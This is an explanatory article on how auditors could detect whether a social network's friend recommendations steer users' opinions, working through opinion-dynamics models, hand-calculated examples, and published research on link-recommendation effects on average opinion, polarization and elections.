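# How to detect whether a social network's friend recommendations are steering its users' opinions

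## Friend recommendations, opinion distributions and what counts as steering

Social networks use friend recommendations to suggest people a user might befriend or follow. Facebook calls its version "People You May Know", and X, formerly Twitter, calls its version "Who to Follow". LinkedIn, Instagram, Snapchat and the Russian network VK have similar features. The companies run them for growth, since newcomers with no connections find little to read and soon leave. But a new friend also supplies part of what a user reads, including opinions, so a company that suggests links to hundreds of millions of people has some influence over whose opinions they see. In principle, such suggestions could shift opinions across a whole network, and a company could choose them for that purpose. Detecting either is hard, partly because ordinary suggestions made for commercial reasons can shift opinions too.

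### How a platform picks the people it suggests

Most large systems work in two steps. A fast search first finds a pool of plausible candidates for each user, because scoring every possible pair would take too much computation. A slower model then ranks the pool, and the user sees the top of the list.

According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, the candidates on Facebook include friends of friends and members of the user's groups. The system ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each profile, based largely on predictions of whether the user will send a request and whether the other person will accept it. The signals include how many requests the candidate has left pending and the share of mutual friends between the two. X's *Account Recommendations* lists uploaded phone and email contacts, location, likes and reposts among its sources. X ranks accounts by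 how likely the user is to follow them and engage with them positively. Both companies also filter out accounts that may break their rules.

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a model that VK's engineers built to rank friend suggestions on a network of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. The model learns from a log of past suggestions to predict whether user u will add candidate v as a friend. Each entry records when VK showed v to u, and counts as positive if u added v and as negative if u did nothing or hid the suggestion. The model's only profile inputs are gender, age and number of friends. It also uses the pattern of friendships and a trainable code for each user. In a live test, users added 16 percent more friends from its recommendations than from the existing system's.

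People often befriend those who think as they do, so a model that fits friendships closely can end up sorting users by political opinion, even though that description doesn't include opinion as an input.

A platform can also judge a recommendation by what happens after the user accepts it. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013), which describes Twitter's original "Who to Follow" service, reports a basic measure called the follow-through rate, the number of follows divided by the number of suggestions shown. The team thought this insufficient because some follows are worth more than others, so they also measured how much a user engaged with the new account afterwards. For an auditor, this means that a platform calling a suggestion "relevant" may mean either that the user accepts it or that it keeps the user active.

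### Opinions as numbers on a graph

Researchers who model all this treat the network as a graph, in which each user is a node and each friendship or follow is an edge. That is why the technical literature often calls a friend suggestion an "edge recommendation"; "link recommendation" means the same. A Facebook edge runs both ways, because both people agree to it. An edge on X has a direction. An opinion on a single question becomes a number between 0 and 1, say 0 for firm opposition to a new tax and 1 for firm support. (Some authors use a scale from −1 to 1.)

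The opinion distribution is the full set of these numbers. If eight users all stand at 0.5, and four then move to 0.25 and four to 0.75, the average is still 0.5, so an auditor who tracked only the average would miss the split into two camps. Polarization, defined here as the sum of squared distances from the average, rises from 0 to 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 when the group splits. But six users at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1 also have an average of 0.5 and a polarization of 0.5, even though they are a near-consensus with two dissenters, so an auditor also needs to examine the shape of the distribution.

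### Three models of how opinions move

A model of opinion dynamics is a rule that turns today's opinions into tomorrow's, given who listens to whom. The simplest carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t, and W is a table of trust weights, where wᵢⱼ is the weight user i gives to user j. Each user's weights add up to 1. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, including their own.

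Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.9 to her own opinion and 0.1 to Ben's, while Ben gives 0.7 to his own and 0.3 to Ana's. Ana starts at 1 and Ben at 0. After one step they are at 0.9 and 0.3, and with repeated steps they converge to 0.75, closer to Ana's starting opinion because Ben gives her three times the weight she gives him.

Ana's long-run weight of 0.75 and Ben's of 0.25 are their eigenvector centralities. In general, users' centralities form the list π that satisfies πᵀW = πᵀ and whose entries add up to 1. A user's centrality is high when other central users listen to them. Because πᵀx(t+1) = πᵀWx(t) = πᵀx(t), the average opinion weighted by centrality stays constant as individual opinions converge, so they must converge to that average. (This assumes that influence can travel from any user to any other, and that at least one user keeps some trust in their own opinion.) Amelkin and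 Singh (2019), in *Fighting Opinion Control in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, take this weighted average as the network's opinion. A new link changes W and therefore π, so it can shift the average even if every user's starting opinion stays the same.

What DeGroot's rule lacks is conviction. Any network that meets those conditions ends in unanimity, which is not how large populations behave. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen repaired this by giving each user a fixed inner opinion sᵢ alongside the one they express:

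xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)sᵢ

The number λᵢ measures how open user i is to others' opinions. In their survey of the field, *Opinion Dynamics*, Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) explain that the rule is DeGroot's when λᵢ is 1, and that the user's opinion never changes when λᵢ is 0. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) describes the inner opinion as the one a person would hold in a social vacuum.

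In a second version of the rule, common in work on recommenders, each user takes a plain average of their own inner opinion and their friends' expressed opinions. The two versions are not interchangeable for friend recommendations, although *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) points out that the literature tends to treat them as if they were. Under plain averaging, a user with one friend gives their inner opinion half the weight, and a user with nine friends gives it a tenth, so a recommender that only adds friends makes users more easily influenced by them. With a fixed λᵢ, adding friends does not change the weight users give their inner opinions.

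The plain-averaging version also shows why polarization needs a companion measure. *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (2023) defines disagreement as the sum of squared opinion differences across existing links. Suppose Ana's inner opinion is 1 and Ben's is 0. While they are strangers, polarization is 0.5 and disagreement is 0 because they have no link. Once they become friends, their opinions settle at 2/3 and 1/3, polarization drops to about 0.06, and disagreement rises to about 0.11. A critic of the recommender could accurately cite the rise in disagreement, and a defender could cite the drop in polarization.

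Their average, meanwhile, has stayed at 0.5. When friendships are mutual and carry equal weight in both directions, this version of the model keeps the plain average equal to that of the inner opinions, whatever links are added. An auditor relying on it could therefore never detect a shift in the average. The Friedkin-Johnsen family also cannot represent lasting persuasion, because everyone drifts back to their starting opinion if the links are deleted.

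Bounded-confidence models start from a different observation, that people tend to disregard views far from their own. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over those j with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ r

where j runs over the user and the people they listen to, and r is the width of tolerance. A variant by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues picks random pairs and moves the two closer if they are within range. A wide tolerance leads to consensus and a narrow one to fragmentation, as *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) illustrates; Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, likewise show users settling into separate clusters.

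If users ignore opinions more than r = 0.3 from their own, suggesting a friend at 0.9 to a user at 0.2 has no effect on the user's opinion. Under DeGroot's rule, that friend would pull the user more than an equally trusted friend with a closer opinion. So the choice of model can determine in advance whether links between opposed camps matter. The sharp cut-off is also a simplification, because some people move further from an opposing view instead of ignoring it, and a good argument for a distant view sometimes persuades them.

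None of the three rules accounts for message content, the news, or whether users read what a new friend posts. Their record against data is also poor. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tuned four models on earlier rounds of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later ones, on topics such as immigration in the United Kingdom and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. No model consistently beat a forecast of no change between rounds, and in most cases the tuning removed interaction between people altogether. On simulated data, the same procedure generally recovered the right dynamics, though it failed on one very noisy model. The four models included both bounded-confidence models but not DeGroot's or Friedkin and Johnsen's, and the survey samples different people each round, so the study tested predictions about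 whole populations, not individuals. Even so, the results are a reason for caution. These models can show how a recommender could push opinions in some direction, but they give little basis for saying how far a real one has pushed them.

### Effect, targeting and intent

If opinions on a network shift after the platform changes its friend recommendations, a critic might make any of three claims, each of which needs its own proof. The first, effect, is that the recommendations changed the distribution of opinions compared with some stated alternative. The second, targeting, is that the platform's system recommends links because of their expected effect on opinions, beyond what relevance to the user explains. The third, intent, is that someone at the company chose the change in opinion as a goal. From here on, "steering" means effect and targeting together, whether or not there was intent.

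Friend recommendations can polarize users even when the recommender has no access to their opinions. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network in which every user repeatedly accepts one suggested friend and drops an existing one at random. After each round, all users adjust their opinions to those of their neighbours. In one setting, the recommender used only the number of mutual friends. When it favoured mutual friends strongly enough, the population polarized, as measured by the standard deviation of opinions, and the average opinion leaned to one side. Which side depended on starting opinions and chance, because nothing in the recommender favoured either. With random suggestions, the same population reached consensus.

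At another setting, their recommender matched people with similar opinions. That would not amount to targeting either, since a platform may pair like-minded people because they accept each other's requests. Proving that a system uses political data therefore does not prove that it selects links to change users' politics.

A system might also choose links for their influence but fail to change opinions, because users decline the links or ignore the friends they gain. Targeting could conceivably happen without intent, too. If people posted more once their views had hardened, a ranker trained on long-run activity might learn to favour links that harden views, even though nobody had asked for it. This is conjecture, but it explains why a statistical pattern in the suggestions cannot by itself prove that anyone intended to steer opinions.

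Steering does not have to be malicious. Amelkin and Singh proposed it as a defence for when an outside adversary has shifted some users' opinions. The platform would recommend a few links, chosen for their effect on centrality, to bring the weighted average opinion back to its old value. This is still steering, because the platform intentionally moves opinion towards a chosen target. An owner who preferred a different value could use the same calculation to reach it. Amelkin and Singh ended the paper by calling for research into how to keep platforms from misusing link recommendation "as a tool for malicious opinion control", which they described as more important for society than the technical extensions they had listed.

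### Compared with what?

Each of these claims contains a comparison, and the answer can change with the baseline. In an invented example, the average opinion on a question after a year would be 0.50 if the platform made no suggestions, 0.56 if it used a relevance-only ranker, which orders suggestions purely by the chance of acceptance, and 0.57 under its actual system. The actual system has moved opinion by 0.07 compared with no suggestions, so the claim of effect looks strong. The difference from the relevance-only ranker is only 0.01, and any case for targeting has to rest on that difference.

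No baseline for measuring steering is neutral. A network that grows without suggestions still forms clusters, because people meet friends of friends. In simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues, even random suggestions moved the whole population to one extreme or the other. The mutual-friends recommender shifted the average opinion from where users started, but compared with random suggestions, its effect was to divide people who would otherwise have agreed. Platforms usually test a new recommender against the previous one, as VK did, which cannot reveal an effect that both versions share.

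The feed also makes the effect of friend recommendations harder to isolate, because a platform can show users posts from people they have no link to. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates the two separately. One condition adds links, another spreads posts beyond existing links, and a baseline delivers each post only to the author's neighbours. Live services usually recommend both friends and posts at once, so a study of friend recommendations has to hold the feed's ranking fixed or say that it did not.

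X lets users in the European Union see account suggestions that are not personalized, and Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* describes a similar option. Comparing users who choose this option with other users would be misleading, because people who look for such a setting probably differ from the rest. Even if researchers assigned the setting at random, everyone would start the experiment with friends they had found partly through years of personalized suggestions.

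## How adding links can move a network's average opinion

A new link changes users' centralities, so it can change the opinion a network settles on under DeGroot's rule. This effect can be calculated by hand in a network of five users.

### Two links in a ring of five

Users 1 to 5 form a ring in which each is friends with the two people next to them. In order, their opinions are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.50. At every step, each user adopts the plain average of their friends' opinions. (Nobody here gives weight to their own opinion, but opinions still converge because the ring has an odd number of users.)

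When friendships are mutual and users weigh all their friends equally, eigenvector centrality comes down to counting friends:

centrality = number of friends / (2 × number of links)

To check this, suppose that in a network with m links, each user i divides trust equally among dᵢ friends and has centrality dᵢ/(2m). Each friend of i receives 1/dᵢ of that centrality, which is 1/(2m). A user j with dⱼ friends then receives dⱼ/(2m) in total, which equals j's centrality. These values therefore satisfy πᵀW = πᵀ, the condition that defines centrality.

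In the ring, everyone has a centrality of 2/10, so the weighted average opinion equals the plain average, 0.50. Now suppose the platform suggests users 1 and 3 to each other and they become friends. The network has six links, users 1 and 3 have a centrality of 3/12, and everyone else has 2/12. The weighted average becomes

(3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3) / 12 = 6.7 / 12 ≈ 0.558

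If the platform links users 2 and 4 instead, the result is

(2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3) / 12 = 5.5 / 12 ≈ 0.458

The starting opinions are the same in both cases, but one friend suggestion determines whether all five users end up above or below the middle of the scale.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for any network of this kind. If the network had m links before, one new link moves the average by

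(midpoint of the two new friends' opinions − old average) / (m + 1)

For users 1 and 3, that is (0.85 − 0.50) / 6, or about 0.058. Both links in the example join people who already agree, and each moves the average towards their side. A recommender that pairs like-minded users can therefore shift the average towards whichever side gains more friendships, even if its design doesn't favour that side.

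Dividing by m + 1 also means that each added link matters less as the network grows. To raise the average from 0.50 to 0.55 with links between users whose opinions average 0.9, a platform would have to add one link for every seven that exist, or 4 billion on a network like VK's, which has 28 billion friendships. A recommender might add that many over the years, but a handful of well-chosen suggestions would barely change the average.

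### Choosing links to undo a shift

Amelkin and Singh proposed a defense for networks where an outsider has changed some users' opinions. The platform may add k links to bring the weighted average back. In the ring, suppose the outsider persuades user 5 to move from 0.3 to 0.55, which raises the average to 0.55. If the platform then links users 2 and 4, the average becomes (5.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 12, which is 0.50 again. The platform restores the average by giving more weight to these two users, whose opinions are below it, without trying to change user 5's mind.

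Formally, the platform looks for the k links that minimize

| π̃ᵀx̃ − πᵀx |

where x and x̃ are the opinions before and after the attack, and π and π̃ are the centralities before and after the new links. The old average enters only as a single number to aim for, so the method does not need to know which users the outsider reached.

Finding the best k links is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly when the network is large. Amelkin and Singh (2017) prove this in *Disabling External Influence in Social Networks via Edge Recommendation*, an earlier version of the work. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. For each number, they create a pair of users who both hold it as their opinion. They then make everyone friends except the two members of each pair, so the only links left to add are those within pairs.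 Adding one of these links contributes that pair's number to the sum that sets the new average. A fast way to find k links that restore the average exactly would therefore also find k numbers that reach the total, and no known fast method does that for every list.

Checking every combination of links is impractical too. A network of 4,039 users has about eight million possible pairs, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose just three of them. But this gives users little protection, because a platform that wants to move opinion needs only a good set of links, not the best one. Amelkin and Singh build such a set by scoring each possible link on its own, adding the most useful ones, recalculating and repeating.

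### What one directed link does

On a service like X, user r can follow user c without c following back. Suppose r gives c a share θ of their trust and scales down everyone else's share. To work out the effect, Amelkin and Singh use mean first passage times, which describe a walker who moves at random from each user to someone that user listens to, with the trust weights as probabilities. The mean first passage time m(i, j) is the average number of steps the walker takes to first reach j from i. A walker who starts at i takes 1/πᵢ steps on average to return, so a short return time means high centrality.

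This makes r's new centrality easy to find. With probability 1 − θ, the walker leaves r by an old route and needs m(r, r) steps to return, as before. With probability θ, the walker steps to c and then needs another m(c, r) steps. The new average return time is

R = (1 − θ) m(r, r) + θ (1 + m(c, r))

and r's new centrality is 1/R. More generally, the new centrality of any user j is

πⱼ × [1 − θ (m(c, j) − m(r, j) + 1) / R]

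where m(c, c) counts as zero.

In an invented network of three people, Cleo, a celebrity, gives 0.9 of her trust to herself and 0.1 to Dan. Dan gives 0.5 to himself, 0.4 to Cleo and 0.1 to Eve. Eve gives 0.6 to herself and 0.4 to Cleo. Their centralities are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and a random walk takes 60 steps on average to get from Cleo to Eve. If Cleo follows Eve with a weight of 0.1, Cleo's return time rises from 1.25 to 1.475, and Eve's centrality becomes 0.04 × (1 + 0.1 × 59 / 1.475) = 0.20, five times what it was. If Eve's opinion is 1 and the other two are at 0.5, the weighted average rises from 0.52 to 0.60. If Eve follows Dan with the same weight instead, the average falls from 0.520 to 0.518.

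The score of a link is the drop it causes in the weighted average:

f(r, c) = (θ / R) × Σⱼ πⱼ (m(c, j) − m(r, j) + 1) x̃ⱼ

(The paper prints m(r, c) instead of m(c, r) in the denominator of this score, which does not follow from its own formula for the centralities.)

If r is obscure, the return time R is very long and the score is close to zero, whatever c thinks. The average depends most on whom influential people listen to. A platform that could add only a few dozen links would therefore show its chosen suggestions to people like Cleo, and Cleo's followers would see nothing unusual. A platform without that limit could work through ordinary users instead. When θ is small, the score is roughly proportional to r's centrality, so a thousand minor users who all follow the same account can shift the average about as much as one user with their combined centrality.

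The work of computing exact passage times grows with the cube of the number of users. Amelkin and Singh reduce this work by considering only links from the most central users and by estimating the passage times from one long random walk. The walk visits central users often, so the estimates that matter most settle quickly. They also shorten the sum in the score by leaving out most of the less central users. On a test network of 100 users, a sum over only the most central tenth ranked the links in nearly the same order as the full calculation.

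### Tests on synthetic and real networks

Amelkin and Singh tried the method on three synthetic networks of 1,024 users each and three real ones: a karate club with 34 members, part of Facebook with 4,039 users, and the trust network of the review site Epinions, with about 32,000. They gave every user a random opinion between 0 and 1, then set the opinions of a random tenth of the users (or, in the karate club, five people) to 1. They then added links ten at a time until the average opinion was close to its original value or they had added 200 links.

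On scale-free-like networks, where a few users have far more influence than the rest, 20 to 60 new links were enough. The Facebook sample already had 181,000 links, and by the equal-weight rule from the ring, undoing a rise of 0.05 on a network of that size would take thousands of new ones. Presumably, so few were enough because of those users' influence and how much trust each new link carries.

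Every method did poorly on the third synthetic network, a random graph in which no user stands out. Amelkin and Singh attribute this to the uniformly low value of the missing links. The graph's density may also have contributed. It had 261,000 links, while the other two synthetic networks had about 4,000 and 8,000, and a new link in it would share a user's trust with some 250 others.

A simpler score favours links from central users with high opinions to less central users with low ones. It did almost as well for the first ten or twenty links, then fell behind on every network but one. Knowing who is influential overall is enough to pick the first few links, but after that a platform also needs to know who influences whom.

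The 2017 version of the work reports a less favorable result. On a scale-free network of 250 users, with 16 users' opinions set to 1, Amelkin and Singh needed 85 links to restore the average using exact scores. With approximate scores, they stopped after 180 links, when the average was still about 10 percent away from its original value. The "few dozen links" finding is therefore specific to particular networks and attacks.

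### Other goals for the same tool

A platform could aim to change the spread of opinions and leave the average alone. Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, looked for the k links that most reduce the sum of polarization and disagreement. They used the version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule in which mutual friendships cannot move the plain average. In that model, a link between users u and v lowers the sum by

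(zᵤ − zᵥ)² / (1 + rᵤᵥ)

Here z is a user's expressed opinion before the link, and r measures how far apart the two users are in the network, on a scale from 0 to 2. For two strangers with opinions of 1 and 0 and no other friends, r is 2 and the sum falls by 0.33, from 0.50 to 0.17. The denominator only varies between 1 and 3, so the size of the fall depends mostly on the gap in opinions, and the best links tend to join people who disagree strongly.

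On four networks small enough for Zhu and colleagues to check every combination of up to eight links, their step-by-step method came very close to the best combination. On thirteen networks of about 4,000 to 24,000 users, adding 50 links lowered the sum by 2.8 to 7.3, or roughly 0.05 to 0.15 per link. That is well below the 0.33 in the example of the two strangers, probably because existing friends had already drawn most people's expressed opinions together. A faster version of the method ran on a network of more than a million users.

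Added links could also sway elections, which is more worrying. *Recommending Links to Control Elections via Social Influence* (Corò, D'Angelo and Velaj, 2019) models an election in which each voter ranks the candidates and a campaign message spreads at random along links from a small group of starting users. Every voter who receives the message moves the campaign's candidate up one place, so only those who ranked the candidate second change their vote. A manipulator adds links from the starting users to other voters to maximize the candidate's margin. Corò and colleagues prove that choosing links one at a time, by their effect on the candidate's vote, achieves at least about a fifth of the best possible gain in the margin.

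Their largest test used a Twitter network of 465,017 users and five candidates. Without new links, the chosen candidate trailed the strongest rival by 239 votes. With about 4,650 new links selected for their effect on the vote, the candidate led by about 90,000. Ordinary ways of choosing links from the same starting users also produced large leads, about 43,000 from linking them to people with similar neighbours and about 42,000 from linking them to the best-connected people. So nearly half of the gain came from giving the campaign's starting users more ordinary links. The rest depended on selecting links for their effect on the vote, and only that part would count as targeting.

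The setup explains much of the size of these leads. Corò and colleagues set the chance that a message passes along a link to one divided by the number of accounts the recipient listens to. Someone who listens to a single account therefore always receives its message, and this Twitter network averages fewer than two links per user. The setup also includes no campaigning for the other candidates.

Gezha, Sukharev and Kozitsin (2026), in *Optimizing the Social Network in the SCARDO Model*, model a platform owner who adjusts how likely friendships are between whole groups of users, such as age groups, instead of choosing individual links. The owner's goal is to reach a preferred opinion distribution by a deadline. They convert this into a problem with a known solution, in which the network stays fixed and the owner tunes the filter that decides which friends' messages get through. Friend suggestions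 and feed ranking can therefore have similar effects in the model. The conversion may be inexact, because the filter can treat members of the same group differently according to their opinions, while group-wide friendship rates cannot. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes using the results to instruct real friend recommenders to strengthen or weaken ties between groups.

Pushing harder can also backfire. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model a platform that recommends opinions or content, not links, and wants to bring everyone to 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each user's next opinion is a mix of their neighbours' average and a response to the recommendation u:

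u × exp(−α(u − x)²)

A user's response to a recommendation u weakens as u gets further from the user's current opinion x, and α controls how quickly. When everyone receives the same moderate recommendation, the group settles on it. When the recommendation is above a threshold, which is about 0.78 for α = 4, the group can also settle at a different value. For a recommendation of 0.9, the equation gives a value near 0.05. A group that starts in agreement at 0.5 would move to about 0.05, whereas a recommendation of 0.5 would have kept it at 0.5.

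Part of this effect comes from how the model represents rejection. When a user dismisses a recommendation, their response is close to 0, and the rule averages that response with their neighbours' opinions. Rejection therefore moves the user towards the middle of the scale, though in reality it might not change their opinion.

Personal recommendations avoided the problem. The best choice for each user is slightly closer to 1 than their current opinion. With α at 4, it is about 0.35 for someone at 0 and 0.68 for someone at 0.5. Grünter and colleagues prove that repeating this brings everyone to 1 from any starting point. A friend recommender cannot change a friend's opinion, but it could conceivably suggest a series of friends, each with an opinion a little closer to 1.

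### How much depends on the assumptions

All the methods that choose links by opinion need to know what users think. Amelkin and Singh assume that the platform can observe every opinion and has already established that an attack took place. If opinions moved because of the news or a good argument, the same procedure would undo a genuine change of mind. Amelkin and Singh tested their method on randomly generated opinions, as did Zhu and colleagues, and Corò and colleagues generated voters' rankings at random. Real friends tend to agree with each other, so these tests may misjudge the effect of a plausible new link.

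The tests also assume that users accept every suggested link. If users accept one suggestion in ten, 60 links take 600 suggestions. Acceptance may be especially low for the most valuable suggestions, which would have an influential person listen to someone new in Amelkin and Singh's method and would connect people who disagree in Zhu and colleagues' method. Amelkin and Singh wrote in 2017 that a platform could raise acceptance by considering only friends of friends. That would leave fewer useful links to choose from, but it would also make the suggestions look more like ordinary ones, which could make them harder to detect.

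Trust weights are another weak point. Cleo gave Eve a tenth of her trust, which is a lot for a celebrity to give a stranger. If she had given a hundredth, Eve's centrality would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.06 instead of 0.20, and the average would have reached 0.53 instead of 0.60. Amelkin and Singh assume that the platform can estimate these weights but not control them. A platform with a ranked feed has some control, because the ranking affects how often Cleo sees Eve's posts.

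The most important assumption is that influence lasts, as it does under DeGroot's rule. The table gives the plain average of the five ring users' final opinions under DeGroot's rule and three alternatives.

| Rule | No new link | Users 1 and 3 linked | Users 2 and 4 linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.500 | 0.558 | 0.458 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, openness fixed at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.476 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, plain averaging | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
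| Bounded confidence, tolerance 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.494 |

When users give half the weight to a fixed inner opinion, the shift shrinks by nearly half. Under plain averaging, it disappears. Under bounded confidence, users 1 and 3 converge at 0.85 and influence nobody else, because their other friends' opinions are too far from theirs. If an auditor uses a single model to calculate the effect of a set of recommendations, the result therefore depends partly on the choice of model.

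Even under favourable rules, adjusting links can only change how much weight people's existing opinions carry. Estrada and colleagues describe a bounded-confidence model in which a controller strengthens and weakens links over time to bring everyone to a target opinion. This works only if the target stays between the lowest and highest opinions in the population, and if the population never splits into groups whose opinions are too far apart for them to interact. Once everyone has moved past the target, the controller cannot bring them back. A controller who can act on people's opinions directly does not have these limits.

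In Amelkin and Singh's tests, the rest of the network also stays fixed while the platform adds its links. On a live service, users constantly make and drop their own connections, and each change alters the centralities the platform used to choose its links.

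## Simulations of recommenders that have no political aim

An auditor needs to know how much an ordinary recommender changes opinions before treating a change as a sign of targeting. Researchers usually estimate this with simulations, because they can run the same network with and without a recommender.

In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) simulated well-known recommenders on real parts of the Twitter network. They gave each user a position in several dimensions, which stand for attitudes to different public issues. The recommenders changed the links between users, while opinions changed according to DeGroot's rule. They measured polarization from both the links and the positions, and found that some recommenders raised it while others lowered it.

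The results of later simulations conflict in the same way, mostly because the simulations differ in whether new friends replace old ones, how users respond to what they read, and when researchers measure the outcome.

### Keeping old friends or replacing them

The result most favourable to platforms comes from *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, by Yanbang Wang and Jon Kleinberg. Using the plain-averaging version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, they define "conflict" as the sum of polarization and disagreement, and prove that adding a link between any two people never raises it. The formula that Zhu and colleagues used to choose links gives the size of the fall, which is zero if the two people already express the same opinion.

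Wang and Kleinberg then tested 13 methods on samples of the Reddit and Twitter networks. Twelve look for likely friendships, using anything from counts of mutual friends to neural networks, and the other only minimizes conflict. The researchers hid 100 real links among 100 to 1,000 pairs of users who had no link, and each method spread a fixed total weight over all these candidate links. Only the real links took effect, because the researchers assumed that users would refuse the rest. Each method's score was the resulting fall in conflict divided by the largest fall possible with the same total weight.

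On Reddit, one of the neural networks scored as high as 0.95, while the Jaccard index, which divides the number of friends two users share by the number that either has, mostly stayed below 0.2. Both are designed only for relevance, yet their effects on conflict differed about fivefold. The conflict minimizer was the worst at finding real links but usually reduced conflict the most, because the few it found were very effective.

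Relevant recommendations can also reduce conflict because the most effective links are between users who already have some connection through others. In a simulated network of two large groups joined by two small "bridge" groups, links within a large group did little to reduce conflict. Links between the large groups reduced it much more, especially when both users had contacts in the better-connected bridge group. A recommender that looks for friends of friends can find such pairs.

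The theorem applies only to total conflict, so polarization, which is one part of that total, can rise while conflict falls. Suppose Ida has an inner opinion of 0.8 and one friend, Jon, at 0. Kim has an inner opinion of 0.2 and one friend, Lea, at 1. Their expressed opinions settle at 0.533 for Ida, 0.267 for Jon, 0.467 for Kim and 0.733 for Lea. If Ida and Kim become friends, they move closer together, to 0.514 and 0.486. But Ida now pulls Jon up less, and Kim pulls Lea down less, so Jon and Lea move further apart, to 0.257 and 0.743. Conflict falls from 0.253 to 0.251, as the theorem requires, while polarization rises from 0.111 to 0.118.

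Lower conflict doesn't mean users are better off, either. Wang and Kleinberg define unhappiness as disagreement plus the sum of squared gaps between people's inner and expressed opinions, and they prove that conflict and unhappiness add up to the same total whatever the links. When Ana and Ben, with inner opinions of 1 and 0, became friends in the earlier example, conflict fell from 0.50 to 0.17 and unhappiness rose from 0 to 0.33.

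The theorem also assumes that users keep all their old friends. Suppose Ana and Abe have inner opinions of 1, Ben and Bea have inner opinions of 0, and the only friendships are Ana with Ben and Abe with Bea. Conflict is 0.33. A recommender suggests Ana to Abe and Ben to Bea. If everyone accepts and keeps their old friend, conflict stays at 0.33, because the new friends already agree. If everyone accepts the same suggestions but drops their old friend, the network splits into two pairs, one with opinions of 1 and the other with opinions of 0, and conflict triples to 1.

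Many simulations that find polarization remove an old link whenever they add a new one. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that attention is limited, so a user who gains a friend pays less attention to someone else. Replacement also keeps the number of links constant, so researchers can rule out a denser network as the cause of any change.

Dantas Franco and colleagues, whose simulation works this way, vary how much their recommender relies on mutual friends and how much on similar opinions. The score for mutual friends is their number raised to a power. With a power of 3, and leaving aside a noise term, the system is 27 times as likely to suggest someone with three mutual friends as someone with one. The score for opinions works similarly, so halving the gap between two users makes a suggestion eight times as likely. Opinions then follow the rule

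xᵢ(t+1) = 0.99xᵢ(t) + 0.1 × the average of tanh(0.3xⱼ(t)) over i's friends

The function tanh levels off at 1, which limits the influence of extreme friends. A group whose members agree settles where x = 10 tanh(0.3x), at about 9.95 on a scale that ends at 10. So in this model any group that loses contact with its opponents becomes extreme.

When similar opinions had most of the weight, the population polarized once the power reached about 1, and split into two camps of roughly equal size. When mutual friends did, polarization required a higher power and usually produced one large camp and many small opposing ones. If all users are at 9.95 or −9.95, an even split has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 9.95, while an 80 to 20 split has an average of about 6 and a standard deviation of about 8. The recommender that ignored opinions therefore caused less polarization but a much more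 one-sided average.

Adding a weak preference for mutual friends (with a power below 1) to strong opinion matching kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme. Opinions were least extreme when opinion similarity had between half and three quarters of the weight.

A recommender's effect also depends on the starting network. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) compared three recommenders that use only the network, including a version of Twitter's, with one that matches opinions. They ran each with a bounded-confidence rule, and again with a rule under which users share evidence about a factual claim. Under both rules, the recommenders strengthened echo chambers only if like-minded users already had considerably more links with each other than with opponents. If the network had already split into camps, the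 recommenders had almost no effect, and sometimes reversed the split slightly. An auditor who first examines a platform after it has split could therefore find that its recommender has almost no effect, even if it helped cause the split.

In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) isolate the effect of limiting new friends to friends of friends. They simulate 100 users, half holding each of two opinions. At each step, one user either copies a random friend's opinion or replaces a friend with someone who shares the user's own. In one version the new friend can be anyone in the network, and in the other only a friend of a friend. When users replaced friends often, choosing from the whole network left two camps of almost equal size. Choosing only from friends of friends broke the network into many small groups, most commonly of about eight users when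 the starting network was tightly clustered. Users chose new friends who agreed with them in both versions, so the fragmentation came from restricting the choice to friends of friends.

### How users respond to what they read

Users may also show biased assimilation, the tendency to be influenced more by opinions similar to their own. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarizes simulations that include this bias. Without it, some recommenders lowered polarization and others raised it slightly. With a strong bias, polarization rose under every recommender, but less than it did with no recommender. If a critic cited such a rise as evidence against a recommender, the platform could reply that its users would have polarized more without it.

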